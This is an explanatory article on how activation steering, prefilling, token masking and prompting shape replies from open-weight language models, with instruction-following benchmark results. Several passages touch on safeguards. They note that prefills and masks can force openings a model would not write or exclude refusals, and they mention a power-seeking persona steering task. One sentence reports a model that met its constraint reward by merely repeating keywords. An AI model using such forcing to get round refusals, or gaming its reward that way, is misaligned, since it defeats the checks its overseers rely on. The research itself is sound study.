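# Steering, prefilling and instruction following in open-weight language models

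## How a chat model produces a reply, and four places to intervene

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next token, or piece of text. Chat assistants are language models that developers have trained further to answer requests. Some developers publish their models' trained parameters, or weights. Anyone with suitable hardware can run these open-weight models, inspect the numbers they compute and change them. Whoever holds the weights can control a reply in four ways: ask for something in the prompt, alter the network's internal activations as it runs (activation steering), write the first words of the reply and let the model continue (prefilling), or forbid every next token that would break a required format (constrained decoding).

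Which of the four interventions works best depends on the task. A model may fail to follow an instruction about the format of its answer but keep to that format once someone has written the first few words. On other tasks, a plain request works better than changing the activations. These differences matter to people who need output that a program can parse. They also matter when interpreting experiments, because a reply that a researcher forced may be weaker evidence about the model than one it gave on request.

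### From tokens to a reply

Before a model processes a text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, each of them an entry in a fixed vocabulary. A common word is often one token, a rare word several, and a character such as "{" can be a token by itself. Given the tokens so far, the model computes one number for every entry in the vocabulary. This raw score is the token's logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

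p(i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change them. Adding 1 to a single logit multiplies that token's odds by e, about 2.7.

A sampling program then draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer sequence. This repeats until the program draws a token that marks the end of the reply. Users can adjust the draw with a setting called temperature, which divides all the logits before the softmax. A temperature below 1 makes the most likely token even more likely, and a temperature of zero means, by convention, always taking the token with the highest logit.

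Between the incoming tokens and the outgoing logits lies a stack of layers, several dozen in a typical model. Each token position carries a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, which starts out as a representation of the token itself. Every layer reads from this running vector and adds to it. Its name is the residual stream. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, write the work of one layer as two additions to the vector hᵢ at position i:

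hᵢ′ = hᵢ + Attn(h₁, …, hᵢ)

hᵢ″ = hᵢ′ + MLP(hᵢ′)

The attention step, Attn, moves information between positions. The MLP, a small feed-forward network, works on each position separately. After the last layer, one more matrix converts the vector at the final position into logits. All these intermediate numbers are called "activations".

Attention is how a word in a question can affect a word in the answer. Each layer has several attention heads, and each head multiplies the vector at the current position by a learned matrix to obtain a query, q. Two other learned matrices give every available position j a key, kⱼ, and a value, vⱼ. The head's output is a weighted average of the values:

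o = Σⱼ aⱼvⱼ / Σⱼ aⱼ, with aⱼ = exp(q · kⱼ / √d)

where d is the length of the keys. Positions whose keys align with the query get large weights. Suppose a request contains the word "JSON", the name of a common data format whose objects begin with "{". A head at the start of the reply whose query matches the key at that word copies part of the word's value into the local residual stream, and later layers can turn this into a higher logit for "{". Attention in these models is causal, which means that a position draws on itself and on earlier positions only. Text near the beginning can influence everything after it, and nothing acts backwards.

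### Instruction tuning and the chat template

Developers first train the network to predict the next token on a huge body of text. The result is a base model, which continues documents. Given a question, it may well produce more questions, since lists of questions are common. Developers then use instruction tuning, which is further training on requests paired with good replies. Many also add reinforcement learning from human feedback. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) describes this as two stages, in which developers train a reward model on human preferences and then optimise the language model to score well on it. Both kinds of training change the weights so that a fitting reply becomes more probable after a request, but neither adds a separate step that checks the reply against the request.

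A chat model still only continues a sequence of tokens. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, part of the documentation for a widely used library for running open models, treats this as the key to understanding chat models. The model receives the conversation as one string, in which special tokens mark which text belongs to the system (standing directions, usually from the application's developer), the user and the assistant. The chat template is the rule for inserting these tokens.

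Suppose the developer's direction is "Answer briefly." and the user writes "What is the capital of Peru?" The string begins with a marker that opens the system's turn, followed by "Answer briefly." and an end-of-turn marker. The user's turn follows, with its own opening marker, the question, and another end-of-turn marker. The string ends with a marker that opens the assistant's turn, so the next token the model produces is the first token of the reply. When the reply is complete, the model produces an end-of-turn marker and the sampling program stops.

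The markers vary between models. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B use different ones even though they descend from the same base model, and Hugging Face warns that the wrong markers make performance drastically worse. If a developer leaves out the marker that opens the assistant's turn, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it. The assistant role therefore depends partly on a few correctly placed tokens, and whoever assembles the input can also add text after the last of them.

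### Where each intervention acts

Ostermann and colleagues picture a model's behaviour as movement over a landscape. Fine-tuning (further training of the weights) reshapes the landscape, prompting changes the starting point, and steering deflects the path. Prefilling and masking also fit this picture easily enough, though Ostermann and colleagues don't include them. A prefill sets the first steps of the path, and a mask blocks off part of the landscape.

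A prompt adds tokens before the marker that opens the assistant's turn. The model computes residual-stream vectors for these tokens, and they influence the reply through attention. The prompt doesn't change the weights. It also doesn't change which replies are possible, because every token keeps some probability, including those the instruction rules out.

Activation steering changes the vectors, not the text, usually by adding a fixed direction to the residual stream at a chosen layer. Zhu and Zhu describe prompting as adding token representations and steering as modifying existing ones. The person steering can set the direction, strength, layer and token positions, but steering, too, leaves every token possible. Many methods repeat the change at every generated token, whereas a prompt affects the reply only through attention and the tokens already written.

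A prefill puts tokens after the marker that opens the assistant's turn. The model computes vectors for these tokens the same way it does for tokens it generated. The prefill fixes the opening of the reply, but the model generates every later token from its ordinary probabilities, so it can still drop the format halfway through or contradict the opening.

A token mask acts last, after the model has computed the logits. At each step, a program determines which tokens the required grammar allows and removes the rest before sampling. The model's ranking still decides among the remaining tokens. This guarantees the structure of the whole reply, provided the reply isn't cut off, but the content can still be wrong, as when a valid JSON object names the wrong capital.

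A small calculation with invented numbers shows how differently these act on a single choice. Suppose the user who asked about Peru wants the answer as JSON but has not yet said so, and only three tokens could start the reply: "Sure" with a logit of 5, "The" with 3 and "{" with 1. Their exponentials are about 148.4, 20.1 and 2.7, which sum to 171.2, so "Sure" has a probability of about 86.7%, "The" 11.7% and "{" 1.6%.

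Now the user adds "Reply in JSON", which raises the logit of "{" by 2. The odds of "{" grow more than sevenfold, but its probability is still only about 10.7%, so roughly nine replies in ten open with something else. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability drops to 1.8%. At a temperature of zero, "{" never appears, because "Sure" has the higher logit unless the instruction adds more than 4 to the logit of "{". An experiment at temperature zero that counted only correct replies would record a complete failure, even though the instruction affected the computation.

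A mask that allows only "{" gives it 100%, whatever its logit. A prefill writes "{" without consulting the model at all, and the logits at that position play no part. Activation steering works through the logits, as the instruction did. If a vector happened to raise "{" by 2 and left the other two tokens alone, the outcome would be the same 10.7%. (Real vectors shift many logits at once.)

### Obeying and being steered

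The matching 10.7% means that the output alone cannot show which route produced it, so this section distinguishes obeying from being steered by the route. A model *obeys* when it reads a request and chooses a reply that fits. It is *steered* when something changes the reply by another route. "Reads" and "chooses" mean only that the request's tokens are in the context and that the reply fits because of the request's content. They imply nothing about awareness. "Steered" covers prefills and masks as well as activation steering.

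Changing the request can show whether a model is following an instruction to write JSON or being forced to. If the user asks for XML instead, a model that was following the instruction switches to XML. The reply still begins with "{" if a mask restricts the output to JSON or if someone has prefilled that token.

A prompt can change a model's output without the model following an instruction. A context full of JSON makes "{" more likely even in a base model without any instruction tuning, because documents tend to continue as they began. Instruction following can also occur alongside other influences in the same reply. A model may continue a forced opening and then follow the user's instructions, and a mask has no effect at a step where the model would have picked a permitted token anyway. Commercial products combine these methods on purpose. Anthropic's *Structured outputs*, which documents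 a feature that makes Claude models' replies fit a JSON schema (a formal description of the permitted fields), states that the service masks tokens and also inserts a system prompt explaining the expected format. A valid reply from this feature does not show whether the model would have complied without the mask.

### Why the subject concerns open weights

Someone who runs a model on their own machine can read and overwrite the residual stream, see every logit, build the token string by hand and remove candidate tokens before sampling. A customer of a hosted service sends messages and receives what the provider returns, and can't reach the activations unless the provider builds a way to do so. Providers have also withdrawn forms of access they used to offer.

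Prefilling is the clearest case. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* once recommended it for skipping preambles, enforcing JSON or XML and keeping a character consistent in role play. According to Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, the Claude 4.6 models, Claude Mythos Preview and their successors now return an error when the last message in a request is a partly written assistant turn. Earlier models still accept one, and developers may still place assistant messages elsewhere in the conversation. Anthropic's stated reason is that better instruction following has made most prefills unnecessary. That may well be true for customers who want tidy output, but better instruction following does not help a researcher who wants to know how a model continues an opening it would not have written.

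Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* lists the same error for prefills on the company's newest models. It adds that customers cannot turn off the models' reasoning or force them to call a particular tool. By default, the service also rejects a request that includes earlier reasoning if the developer has edited the messages that came before it.

Access to token probabilities has narrowed too. Dong (2025) announced in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* that Google's Gemini models would return log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities described above, for the chosen token and its leading alternatives. J_Kvt later reported on Google's developer forum, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, that these two models returned no log probabilities, and a reply confirmed that this was intended for all 3.X models. At OpenAI,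 access depends on the model. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must remove the log-probability and temperature settings from a request unless they set the model's reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Luna offer that setting, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not.

Hosted services still sell only one of the three interventions that go beyond a request, the token mask, and they restrict how customers can use it. In Anthropic's version, the customer supplies a schema and the service compiles it into a grammar that constrains the final answer but not the model's reasoning. A safety refusal overrides the schema, and customers cannot combine JSON output with a prefill. So nobody outside the company can use this feature to see what a current Claude model writes when the permitted tokens exclude a refusal.

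With open weights, a researcher can write the beginning of a reply and have the model continue it. One setting in Hugging Face's library enables this prefilling by removing the end-of-turn marker from a partial assistant message. For models that keep their reasoning in a separate field, the same setting can instead leave the reasoning unfinished, so the researcher can write the beginning of that too.

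## Asking in the prompt: how well models follow written constraints

A written instruction affects a reply for as long as it stays in the context, but the share of attention the model gives it varies from token to token. The instruction doesn't rule out any token, so at each step there is a small chance that the model will violate it.

Over a long reply, these small chances add up. Suppose a user asks for a text without commas, and the instruction cuts the probability of a comma to 0.1% at each token. Over 500 tokens, the probability of a reply with no comma at all is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 61%. A request to include a particular word works the other way. If that word has a probability of 1% at each token, it turns up at least once in 99.3% of replies. (Real tokens are not independent, so these figures are only rough.)

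### Constraints that a program can check

Researchers usually test instruction following with constraints that a short program can check, such as a minimum length ("write at least 400 words"), a required or forbidden word, or a format. Jeffrey Zhou and colleagues released the best-known test of this kind, IFEval, in 2023. It has 541 prompts, each with one to three constraints drawn from 25 types.

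IFEval no longer separates good models from one another. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues reported in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025) that models with only 2 billion parameters were scoring above 80%. In June 2026, the leaderboard site LLM Stats listed the open-weight Qwen3.5-27B at 95.0%. Pyatkin and colleagues suspected that developers had trained their models on IFEval's constraint types, and they built a second test, IFBench, with 58 new ones. Its 300 prompts combine these constraints with requests from real chatbot users. One constraint is "Maintain a 2:1 ratio of declarative to interrogative sentences".

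The open-weight model Tülu 3 8B scored 82.4% on IFEval but 28.9% on IFBench, where GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then leading models, also scored below 50%. IFBench's constraints are harder, so the gap alone doesn't prove that models overfit to IFEval. Pyatkin and colleagues found clearer evidence of overfitting by training a model on IFEval's constraint types with different numbers, for example setting sentence limits between 20 and 40 where the test sets them between 1 and 20. That model consistently scored lower on IFEval than models whose training had covered the test's range, because it had partly learned particular numbers rather than the general skill of keeping to a limit.

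Every figure below depends on two scoring choices. Instruction-level accuracy counts each constraint separately, while prompt-level accuracy counts a reply as correct only if it meets all of its constraints. Stanford AIMS Lab's *IFBench* page uses the prompt-level rule. A model that meets three of four constraints, spread evenly over two prompts, scores 75% at the instruction level and 50% at the prompt level. Strict scoring checks only the reply as written, while loose scoring also checks it after removing the first or last line and some formatting marks, so that an opening such as "Here is your summary:" doesn't make the reply fail.

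### Open-weight scores in 2026

MiniMax-M3 was the best open-weight model on Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark* page in November 2026, at 82.9%, just behind the closed Grok 4.3 at 83.3%. The technical reports *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* (2026) and *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt E4B 4GB* (2026) cover NVIDIA models that need less hardware. The name 74B-A9B means that the model has 74 billion parameters in total and uses 9 billion of them for each token.

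| Open-weight model | IFBench score (%) | Source |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3 | 82.9 | Artificial Analysis |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 77.3 | *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super 120B-A12B | 73.0 | *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning 30B-A3B | 72.9 | *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 63.7 | *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* |
| Nemotron 3.5 Bolt E4B | 63.8 | *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt E4B 4GB* |
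| Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | 60.1 | *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt E4B 4GB* |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 58.9 | *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt E4B 4GB* |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 42.8 | *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt E4B 4GB* |

Small differences between scores from different sources mean little. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports a prompt-level score of 72.6% for that model. The later Bolt 74B report gives it a lower score, 71.9%, even though it uses instruction-level loose scoring, which is normally more lenient.

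General ability is a poor guide to these scores. Ai2 (2026), the institute behind IFBench, reported in May that leading Claude models scored between 54.3% and 58.6%, even though Claude Opus 4.7 ranked near the top of Artificial Analysis's index of overall capability. Declan Jackson of Artificial Analysis attributed this to laboratories training heavily for coding and tool use, which rarely improves precise instruction following as a by-product. The top score rose only from 82.9% in May to 83.3% in November.

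### Why instructions fail

Adding constraints lowers the chance that a reply meets them all. Pyatkin and colleagues gave five open-weight models prompts with up to five constraints each. The share of fully correct replies ranged from 6% for Llama 3 8B to 26% for Qwen 72B. Of the fully correct replies, 54% answered prompts with one constraint and only 2% answered prompts with five.

Multiplying the probabilities of meeting each constraint could be enough to produce this pattern. If the prompts were spread evenly over one to five constraints, and models met each constraint independently with a probability of 44%, about 15% of replies would be fully correct. Of those, 57% would be replies to prompts with one constraint and 2% to prompts with five. So these figures give no reason to think that constraints interfere with each other. Independence is only an approximation, though, because most models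 succeeded on the same easy prompts and failed on the same hard ones.

*Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (2025) describes a method that improves instruction following by correcting a model's first reply, with gains of up to 7 percentage points for prompts with two instructions and 4 points for prompts with ten.

Prohibitions are hard to follow because, as in the comma example, a single slip anywhere breaks them. IFBench has a group of constraints on words, several of which apply to every word of the reply, such as "No two consecutive words can share the same first letter". A version of Tülu 3 8B met 7.0% of the constraints in this group, compared with 45.3% of those about counting. Naming a forbidden word may also make the model more likely to use it, because attention can copy the word from the context.

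In a longer context, an instruction competes with more tokens for attention. If a head spread its attention evenly, a 20-token instruction would get 10% of it in a 200-token context and 0.1% in a 20,000-token one. Real heads are selective, which reduces the effect, and training also helps. In *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026), reinforcement learning on constraints raised the model's score for instruction retention from 74.8% to 81.2%.

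In a conversation, how well a model follows a constraint can depend on whether it is revising a text or writing a new one, as well as on distance from the instruction. Pyatkin and colleagues also tested a three-turn version of IFBench, in which the model sees a request and a finished answer, and the user then asks for a rewrite that meets the constraint. A version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that they had trained on single-turn constraints scored 71.7% in this setting, against 45.9% when task and constraint came together. That suggests the model could apply many constraints to an existing text that it missed while writing one. But a model they trained directly from the Qwen2.5-7B base scored lower on rewrites (50.0%) than on single prompts (55.8%).

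Instructions can also conflict with a trained habit. Instruction tuning rewards helpful explanations, so a model may add one even when the user has asked for only a quotation. Sometimes the constraint conflicts with the task itself, as in Pyatkin and colleagues' example of a tiramisu recipe that must not use any word twice. Most models write a good recipe but repeat words.

Further training can reverse this priority. When Pyatkin and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward a Tülu model only for meeting checkable constraints, its IFBench score rose from 25.5% to 44.6%, and its score on the word constraints rose from 7.0% to 48.1%. Its score on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general answer quality, fell from 33.5 to 21.3. One model trained this way was asked to solve a pricing problem for a flower shop while using certain keywords, and it just repeated the keywords in bold. Adding a reward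 for answering the question brought the AlpacaEval score back to 31.6, but the IFBench score was then only 30%. The model's failures before this training were therefore partly due to its priorities, since the same network could meet many more constraints once training rewarded them more than the answer.

### Reasoning before the answer

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. In *When Thinking Fails*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models and found that this often made them worse at following constraints, even though a model can use its reasoning to list the constraints and plan for them. They ran ordinary models twice at a temperature of zero, once normally and once with a prompt to reason step by step, and scored only the final answer. Reasoning lowered accuracy for 13 of 14 models on IFEval, and for all of them on ComplexBench, a set of 1,150 instructions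 in which some constraints depend on others.

The loss varied widely across models. Llama 3 8B fell from 75.2% to 59.0% on IFEval, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from 90.6% to 90.2%. Mixtral 8x7B improved, from 53.0% to 56.4%. Models trained to reason scored slightly lower than their ordinary counterparts. DeepSeek-R1 scored 83.3% against 85.2% for DeepSeek-V3, though the comparison is loose because R1's training also differed in other ways.

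Li and colleagues reviewed more than 1,500 cases by hand. Reasoning helped models meet structural requirements, such as valid JSON, and unusual wording requirements, such as using the letter q six times. It hurt when the model focused on planning the content and missed a simple limit, or when it added something helpful-looking that broke a rule, such as an English translation in a reply that was supposed to contain no English.

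To look for a cause, they measured how much attention the model pays to the constraint while it writes. GPT-4o first marked the words in the prompt that state the constraints. Call this set of tokens C. At step t, layer l gives prompt token j an attention weight aⱼ, averaged over the layer's heads. Constraint attention is the mean of these weights:

α(l, t) = (1/|C|) Σ_{j∈C} aⱼ(l, t)

Li and colleagues averaged α over the tokens of the final answer to get one value per layer, then subtracted the value with reasoning from the value without it. The difference was positive in most cases, meaning that the model attended less to the constraints after reasoning. In Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the drop was larger on average when reasoning had hurt performance, especially in the early and middle layers.

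A drop in attention to the constraint is weak evidence on its own, because a head's attention weights sum to one and a long passage of reasoning takes some weight from every earlier token. The reasoning may also repeat the constraint, and the model can then attend to that copy instead. The larger drop in the failed cases is stronger evidence, as is the finding that reasoning length had no meaningful correlation with compliance. Both suggest that dilution is not the full explanation, but they are correlations, and the comparison between failed and successful cases comes from one small model.

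Newer results do not support a general rule that reasoning harms compliance. When Pyatkin and colleagues trained base models to reason and rewarded them for meeting constraints, these scored higher on IFBench than instruction-tuned models with the same kind of reward: 53.7% against 45.9% for Qwen2.5-7B. On IFEval the order was reversed, at 87.8% and 89.1%. The two groups differed in starting point and permitted length too, so reasoning may not explain all of the gain. In Ai2's May 2026 figures, the top model was Grok 4.20 in its reasoning mode, and Gemini 3 Flash Preview reached 78.0% with reasoning on. None of these figures compares the same 2026 model with reasoning switched on and off. The large losses that Li and colleagues found belong mainly to older models that reasoned because a prompt told them to. (Whether a model follows instructions about the reasoning itself is a separate problem.)

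Li and colleagues also tried four remedies: putting worked examples in the prompt, having the model review its answer in a second pass, letting the model decide whether to reason, and training a separate classifier to make that decision. The classifier was the most consistent. It raised Llama 3 8B's IFEval score from 59.0% to 69.7%, still short of the 75.2% the model reached without reasoning. The second pass helped capable models more. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rose from 57.7% to 74.3%, above its 63.6% without reasoning, but Llama 3.2 1B got worse.

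### Turning up attention to the instruction

Someone with access to the weights can test the role of attention directly by increasing it. Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues (2025) present a method for increasing it, called Instruction Attention Boosting or InstABoost, in *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models*.

1. Put the instruction before the user's request and record which token positions it occupies.
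2. Let each attention head compute its raw scores as usual, one for every earlier position.
3. Add a constant B to the scores of the instruction's positions, in all heads and all layers.
4. Apply the softmax. It multiplies the unnormalised weight of each instruction token by M = e^B and then rescales all the weights so that they again sum to one.
5. Average the values with the new weights, continue through the network, and repeat for every generated token.

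If a head originally gave the instruction a share ψ of its attention, the new share is

ψ′ = Mψ / (Mψ + 1 − ψ)

With M = 19, near the top of the range that Guardieiro and colleagues tried, an instruction's share of attention rises from 5% to 50%, and the share left for everything else in the context drops from 95% to 50%. A share of 0.1%, as in the long-context example above, rises to only 1.9%. The boost therefore changes little in heads that barely attend to the instruction, and it can take much of the attention away from the user's question in heads that already attend to the instruction heavily.

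Guardieiro and colleagues compared the method with a plain instruction, several forms of activation steering, and two earlier ways of redirecting attention, PASTA and SpotLight. PASTA selects certain heads and lowers their attention to everything except the instruction. SpotLight guarantees the instruction a minimum share of attention in every head. They tested Llama 3 8B Instruct on tasks that included expressing an emotion, answering as if seeking power or wealth, answering factual questions, and continuing a toxic text politely. They tuned each method's strength on separate examples and required the output to stay reasonably fluent. The table gives success rates in per cent, with the best steering method chosen separately for each column.

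| Method | Emotion | Persona | Factual questions | Less toxic text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 4.3 | 16.0 | 59.0 | 5.0 |
| Plain instruction | 69.3 | 86.0 | 62.5 | 64.0 |
| Best activation steering | 52.7 | 58.5 | 59.0 | 48.0 |
| PASTA | 82.3 | 88.5 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| SpotLight | 92.7 | 79.0 | 58.0 | 58.0 |
| InstABoost | 88.0 | 92.5 | 62.5 | 62.0 |

Plain prompting beat the best steering method in all four columns. Boosting added almost 19 points on emotion, well beyond the margins of error, and perhaps a few points on persona. On toxicity, boosting and plain prompting differed by 2 points, far less than the margin of error of about ±9 points.

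The methods also failed in different ways as their strength increased. Strong activation steering towards sadness produced repetitive, broken sentences. With SpotLight at a high setting, the language model wrote fluently about feeling sad but ignored the question, which was how to define art. With InstABoost at M = 19, it still answered the question. Guardieiro and colleagues explain the difference with a simplified model in which rules from the instruction compete with rules from the rest of the context. A moderate boost makes the instruction harder to override, but too much weight keeps necessary details of the request from having any effect.

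Boosting adds no information to the context, so the model's gain on emotion means that the instruction's tokens already carried what it needed but had too little influence on the reply. This does not show that the model had failed to read them. In the earlier example about Peru, the instruction raised the logit of "{" by 2, but greedy sampling required more than 4. The instruction had acted in the right place and in the right direction, and a stronger signal from the same tokens would have changed the outcome.

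Where boosting attention to the instruction made no difference, weak attention was probably not the problem. More attention to a request for the correct answer cannot supply a fact the model doesn't know. In the toxicity test, over a third of the continuations stayed toxic with or without the boost, so weak attention is unlikely to explain them. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct corrected many of its own violations on a second pass, when it had the same weights and instruction but also a draft to check, which suggests that some failures lie in acting on the instruction. The 15 tasks did not include constraints that require counting or apply to every word, where keeping track of the reply so far may matter more than attending to the request.

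The ranking of methods can change within one kind of task, as results for single emotions show. When asked to express joy, Llama 3 8B Instruct did so in 38% of replies, and boosting the instruction raised this to 62%. Adding a steering vector (the difference between average activations on joyful and other sentences) achieved 90%, but the fluency score fell from 1.78 to 1.16 out of 2.

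## Adding a vector to the activations

The vector that made Llama 3 8B Instruct express joy in 90% of its replies was computed from recorded activations with simple arithmetic. Of the vectors computed the same way for other behaviours, some work on almost every input, while others have the opposite of the intended effect on nearly half. For any behaviour, adding the vector too strongly ruins the text.

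### The procedure

1. Collect examples that show a behaviour and matching examples that don't.
2. Run the model on all of them and record the residual stream at one layer and one token position.
3. Average the recordings in each group and subtract: v = mean(h⁺) − mean(h⁻).
4. While the model generates a reply, add the result at the same layer: h′ = h + c·v.

The number c sets the strength of the steering, and a negative c steers the model away from the behaviour. Researchers call this method difference in means, or contrastive activation addition when the examples come in pairs. The two groups of examples share a language, a format and usually a topic, and subtracting one group's mean activation from the other's cancels most of what they share.

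Suppose the residual stream had only two dimensions. Three cheerful examples give activations of (3, 2), (2, 4) and (4, 3), with a mean of (3, 3). Three flat ones give (1, 2), (1, 3) and (1, 1), with a mean of (1, 2). The steering vector is the difference between the means, (2, 1). If a new prompt produces the activation h = (0, 2), adding the vector at a strength of 1 gives (2, 3), and adding it at a strength of 3 gives (6, 5).

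The effect on the words is easier to see if we ignore the later layers and compute each candidate token's logit as the dot product of the residual stream with a vector for that token. In this example, the vectors are (−0.5, 1) for "the", (1, 0) for "happy" and (2, −1) for "joy".

| Strength c | Steered state | "the" (%) | "happy" (%) | "joy" (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 2) | 86.7 | 11.7 | 1.6 |
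| 1 | (2, 3) | 42.2 | 42.2 | 15.5 |
| 2 | (4, 4) | 6.3 | 46.8 | 46.8 |
| 3 | (6, 5) | 0.5 | 26.8 | 72.7 |
| 5 | (10, 7) | 0.0 | 4.7 | 95.3 |

At a strength of c = 1, a cheerful word is more likely than not, and "the" is still common enough for the model to build a sentence. At c = 5, the model writes "joy" at nearly every step. Each logit changes linearly with c, by 0 per unit for "the", 2 for "happy" and 3 for "joy", so the token whose logit grows fastest eventually takes almost all the probability. The probability of "happy" therefore rises at first and then falls, even though "happy" is also a cheerful word.

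### Layer, strength and position

The best layer to steer may depend on the behaviour. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, tried every layer of two chat models on questions with two possible answers. The best layer hardly varied between behaviours, so they used layer 13 for Llama 2 7B and layer 21 for Qwen 1.5 14B throughout. But Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, found that the best depth varied between concepts in open-ended replies. They steered three models, the largest with 70 billion parameters, towards 20 concepts such as apathy or describing everything as cooking.

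Trying every layer and strength takes a lot of compute, because each trial means generating and scoring a batch of replies. Robertson and colleagues therefore ranked the layers beforehand by how closely the differences between paired examples agree in direction. Searching only the 15 best-ranked layers cut the average number of trials needed to get within 5% of the best result from 13.7 to 8.2. For 8 of the 60 combinations of model and concept, though, restricting the search made the result noticeably worse.

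A given c also means different things in different places. The length of the residual-stream vector varies with depth and between model families, so a fixed addition can be negligible at one layer and overwhelming at another. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) handles this by expressing strength as a fraction α of the current vector's length:

h′ = h + α‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

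In the example, h has length 2 and v has length about 2.24, so c = 1 corresponds to α = 1.12, which is above the range of 0 to 1 that *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces* covers.

Methods differ most in the tokens at which they add the vector. Tan and colleagues add it at the last token of the prompt, where the model selects its answer. Other methods add it at every prompt token, or only at the tokens of the reply. Zhu and Zhu also describe a schedule that steers only the first few positions. A later section compares this schedule with prompting.

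### Other directions and other edits

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) supplies directions without contrasting examples. It is a separate network, trained to rebuild a residual-stream vector from a small number of directions out of many thousands:

h ≈ b + Σ_f z_f d_f

Here b is a constant vector, d_f is the direction of feature f, and z_f is the feature's activation, which is zero for most features at any given token. Many features correspond to a recognisable concept. The usual way to steer with a feature is to add its direction to h (*SAEScientist-Bench*, 2026): h′ = h + c·d_f.

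Choosing the feature is the hard part, because a feature that responds to a concept in the text doesn't necessarily make the model write about it. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) gives two contrasting examples. One feature responds strongly to the word "primary". Amplifying it moderately has no visible effect, and amplifying it a lot makes the model repeat "school", as though continuing from "primary". The other feature promotes the word "hair". At the right strength, the model writes a coherent sentence about a girl whose hair is a mess, and at a higher strength it repeats "hair".

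Arad and colleagues score each feature by amplifying it once and measuring how much more probable its associated tokens become. High scores are rare in the first half of the network and common in the last third. On AxBench (covered in the next section), discarding low-scoring features raised the result for Gemma 2 9B from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20, and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31. Their headline gain of two to three times is relative to AxBench's own, lower figures for SAEs. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, came close to AxBench's fine-tuning baseline by selecting features with labelled data, though part of the appeal of SAEs was that they needed no labels.

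For suppressing a behaviour, subtracting a fixed vector is crude, since the right amount for one input is too much for another. The alternative is to remove the direction altogether. With u = v/‖v‖, *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) writes this as an orthogonal projection:

h′ = h − (h · u)u

In the example, this turns (0, 2) into (−0.8, 1.6), whose dot product with v is zero. The size of the edit depends on the input, so there is no strength to tune. Later layers can still add the direction back to the residual stream, unless the same edit applies there too.

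Gradient descent can also find a vector directly. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) freezes the model's weights and trains only the vector, starting from zero, to make the desired completions more probable. Bidirectional preference optimisation uses pairs of opposite replies. At each step, it randomly chooses whether to add the vector and train it to make the first reply more likely, or subtract it and train it to make the second more likely. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) applies this method to two Llama 3.1 models, to make them seek or avoid a relationship with the user. The paper trains 32 vectors, varying the layer and the length of training, to find one with a strong effect and little loss of coherence.

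### Inputs that move the wrong way

An average effect can hide failures on individual inputs, so Tan and colleagues measured steering on each input separately, using 40 datasets that are mostly about a model's persona. Each item is a question with two labelled answers, one of which shows the behaviour being steered. They took the logit of that answer minus the logit of the other at seven steering strengths between −1.5 and 1.5, then fitted a straight line. The slope is positive if the vector works as intended and negative if it has the opposite effect.

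In several datasets, almost half of the inputs had a negative slope. Part of the variation came from the labels. The vector worked better on some datasets when the target answer was A and on others when it was B, and "Yes" was generally easier to steer towards than "No". Tan and colleagues had balanced the labels in the training examples, so an imbalance there can't explain this. Datasets that were hard to steer in Llama also tended to be hard in Qwen (a rank correlation of 0.77), which suggests that the difficulty depends more on the behaviour or the dataset than on the model. Vectors usually still worked when an added instruction encouraged or discouraged the behaviour, though somewhat less well, especially in Qwen.

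Better examples might seem the obvious remedy. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested this on 36 similar datasets with Llama 2 7B, using 250 training samples for each vector. They compared seven kinds of prompt, which combine three options: appending the answer, adding an instruction and adding five worked examples. (The eighth combination uses none of these, so the two prompts of a pair would be identical.)

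No kind of prompt was clearly best. All of them shifted the average in the right direction, but about a third of the test samples moved the wrong way, ranging from 3% in the best dataset to 50% in the worst. Vectors built from the same questions with different prompts had cosine similarities from 0.07 (almost perpendicular) to 0.86.

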